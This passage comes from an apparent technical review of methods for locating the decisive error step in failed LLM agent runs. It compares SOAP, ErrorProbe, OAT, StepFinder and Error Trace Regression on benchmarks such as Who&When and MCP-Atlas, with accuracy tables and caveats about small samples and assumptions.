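| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 91 | 29 | 23.2% | 20.3% | 28.3% |

SOAP outperformed every other method that used the same language model. ErrorProbe with GPT-4o did better on the last row, although SOAP reached 30.4 percent there with a different open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. SOAP takes less than a second per run, compared with about six seconds for ErrorProbe.

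Some of these results rest on very few runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues kept half of each collection for testing and averaged over three random splits. Each test on the hand-crafted part had only 29 runs, so a single run changed that test's score by 3.4 points. Correct-Error is much larger but also easier. In two of its seven parts, at least half the runs have no more than two steps, so a random guess at the faulty step in those runs is right at least half the time.

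The scores are more useful to a developer who can inspect several steps. The decisive error was among the three steps SOAP ranked highest in 74.6 percent of the short Who&When runs and 42.5 percent of the long ones.

Stronger language models have caught up with SOAP on some of this data. ErrorProbe with GPT-5 found 49.2 percent of the errors in the short Who&When runs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked newer models directly which step was at fault. GPT-5.6 Terra was right on 52.4 percent of short runs and 35.7 percent of long ones, while Opus 4.8 was right on 46.0 percent of short runs and 39.3 percent of long ones. The study used a different selection of runs, so the comparison with SOAP is rough.

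The models also seem to use different information from SOAP. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues added the task's correct answer to the text, ErrorProbe with GPT-5 improved from 49.2 to 53.4 percent on the short runs, but SOAP fell from 47.6 to 43.4 percent. SOAP's drop may be due to chance. Still, the answer should help a method that checks whether each step is correct, whereas SOAP measures how unusual a step's representation is.

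For longer runs, requiring the exact step may be too strict a test. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Two people marking the same run chose the same step only 40.3 percent of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1 percent of cases. Experts settled the disagreements, and the best automatic method matched the final labels in 24.1 percent of runs.

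### What the failed runs contribute

SOAP doesn't train on step labels, but it uses them to choose its settings. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues set aside a fifth of each collection, with the errors marked, as a validation set. For Who&When, that is about 25 of the short runs and 12 of the long ones. They used these runs to choose the layer of the language model, the band (out of 210 possible for each layer), the strength of the correction, the layers that supply the attention weights and the number of earlier steps to keep.

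They didn't use the test runs for this, so the accuracy figures are fair. But they show what a developer can achieve with at least some marked runs, up to a few dozen. The marked runs were more useful for choosing settings than for training. A simple classifier trained on the same labels scored 43.9 percent on the short runs and 20.7 percent on the long ones.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also tested how much the failed runs themselves contribute by replacing the reference runs with other material and choosing the settings again each time.

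| Source of the directions | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 33.3% | 25.3% |
| Successful runs from another benchmark, MCP-Atlas | 38.1% | 28.7% |
| Failed runs from MCP-Atlas | 42.9% | 28.7% |
| Only the steps before each decisive error | 36.5% | 33.3% |
| The same number of steps, chosen at random | 39.7% | 33.3% |
| All steps of the original failed runs | 47.6% | 34.5% |

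Even random directions did much better than guessing, which would find 12.1 percent of the errors in the short runs and 5.1 percent in the long ones. Much of SOAP's accuracy must therefore come from the language model's representations, the attention weights and the tuning. Failures from MCP-Atlas made a better reference than its successes on the short runs, but made no difference on the long ones.

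The fourth and fifth rows give mixed evidence for the explanation that SOAP works because its directions describe ordinary steps. If that is right, the steps before the error should be an especially good source of directions, since they contain no decisive errors or consequences of them. They did worse than a random selection on the short runs, but better with the DeepSeek model, by 45.0 to 39.2 percent. Steps before the error also come early in a run, so they may not show what ordinary late steps look like.

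SOAP's formulas also never use the fact that a run failed. In another test, GPT-4o generated new runs on the same pool of questions, and the reference included both successes and failures, unlabelled. SOAP scored 46.6 percent on the short runs, almost the same as with failed runs alone, so labelling runs as failed or successful seems to add very little. SOAP gets its information from the text of the steps and uses the marked runs to identify which unusual steps are likely to be errors.

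### Learning what success looks like

Yeh and colleagues take the missing information from successful runs. Their method, OAT, learns how the representations of steps normally change from the start of a task to its end. It uses a *neural controlled differential equation*, in which a network sets how fast a hidden state changes in response to the recorded steps. From the hidden state, OAT reconstructs the representation of each step. If h_t is the actual representation and ĥ_t the reconstruction, the step's score is

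e_t = ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖².

A high score means that the step departs from the course of a typical successful run. OAT flags steps that score above a threshold, which it sets so that a fifth of the steps in held-out successful runs exceed it. If the ordinary steps of failed runs have similar scores, OAT will wrongly flag about a fifth of those too, or roughly ten in a run of 50 steps.

Yeh and colleagues trained OAT on about 80 successful runs from MCP-Atlas and tested it on 88 failed ones, where they had marked every step that contributed to the failure. OAT had an F1 score of 0.435, compared with 0.181 for GPT-5. OAT's model of change over time may not account for much of that lead, since Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector that ignores the order of the steps, scored 0.411.

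OAT assumes that an ordinary step in a failed run would also look ordinary in a successful one. This is close to Doran and Ray's condition that steps that are not errors must sometimes occur in successful runs. The assumption fails for sensible recovery steps if the training runs contained no recoveries, and for correct steps in an unfamiliar kind of task.

OAT can also miss a wrong step that looks normal. In some of Yeh and colleagues' examples, it missed the original error and flagged the later steps where the failure became explicit. Learning from successes therefore doesn't prevent downstream contamination.

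In Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' comparison, OAT found the exact step of the error in 16.7 percent of short Who&When runs and 10.1 percent of long ones. The conditions favoured SOAP, which had reference runs and marked runs from Who&When, while OAT had trained only on MCP-Atlas and kept its published settings. SOAP still scored 38.1 percent on short runs and 28.7 percent on long ones when its reference runs were successes from MCP-Atlas, so learning from failures instead of successes can't explain most of the gap between the two methods.

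### Making failures with a known cause

Another option is to create failures whose faulty step is known from the start. In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) began with real failed runs and had a language model rewrite each one with a different line of reasoning and a different error, and record which step contained the error. This produced 1,564 training runs for the short part of Who&When and 2,604 for the long part, all on tasks that don't appear in the tests.

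StepFinder is a small network that reads the whole run in both directions and learns to give the marked step the highest score. Since the steps that follow the error count as wrong answers in training, the network can learn to tell an error from its consequences. It also adds a *position bias* to each score,

b_t = −(t − 1)/(T − 1),

multiplied by a weight of 0.4 for the short runs and 0.75 for the long ones. T is the number of steps, so the first step loses nothing and the last step loses the full weight.

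Zhu and colleagues report that StepFinder has an accuracy of 29.6 percent on the short runs and 23.0 percent on the long ones. Without the position bias, its accuracy falls to 27.0 and 20.1 percent. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reran StepFinder, it scored only 15.9 and 13.3 percent, but they had replaced its text encoder with the language model that SOAP used.

StepFinder assumes that the ordinary steps and errors the language model writes resemble those in real logs. This assumption could easily be wrong. A model asked to include an error may write an obvious one, while a real agent's decisive error may be a reasonable-looking plan that ignores one of the user's requirements. The model might also put a second error in a step that counts as ordinary.

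The preference for early steps also depends on the task. Qi and colleagues found that critical errors in their tool-use and coding runs often came in the middle or later, because the agents gathered information before making any important decision. On such runs, the position bias would place the error too early.

### Comparing each step with healthy runs

*Error Trace Regression* measures how unusual each step is compared with a reference distribution of healthy runs, then uses that measure and the step's number to estimate the probability that the run is bound to fail. The paper proves that the estimator is consistent, meaning it approaches the true value as data accumulate, but this doesn't guarantee that an unusual step caused the failure.

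The method assumes that healthy runs show how much ordinary steps vary. If the healthy runs all come from easy tasks, the correct steps of a difficult task may look abnormal. The step number could cause a similar problem. If most healthy runs finish by step 20, there would be few healthy steps to compare with step 30 of a larger task, when an agent may rightly still be searching for information.

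On three sets of agent tasks, the method reached a sensitivity of 0.81 for root-cause steps, compared with 0.47 for a method based on the probability that a language model gives each step. These figures aren't comparable with SOAP's accuracy, because sensitivity is the share of true errors that a method flags, regardless of how many other steps it flags, so a method that flagged every step would score 1.
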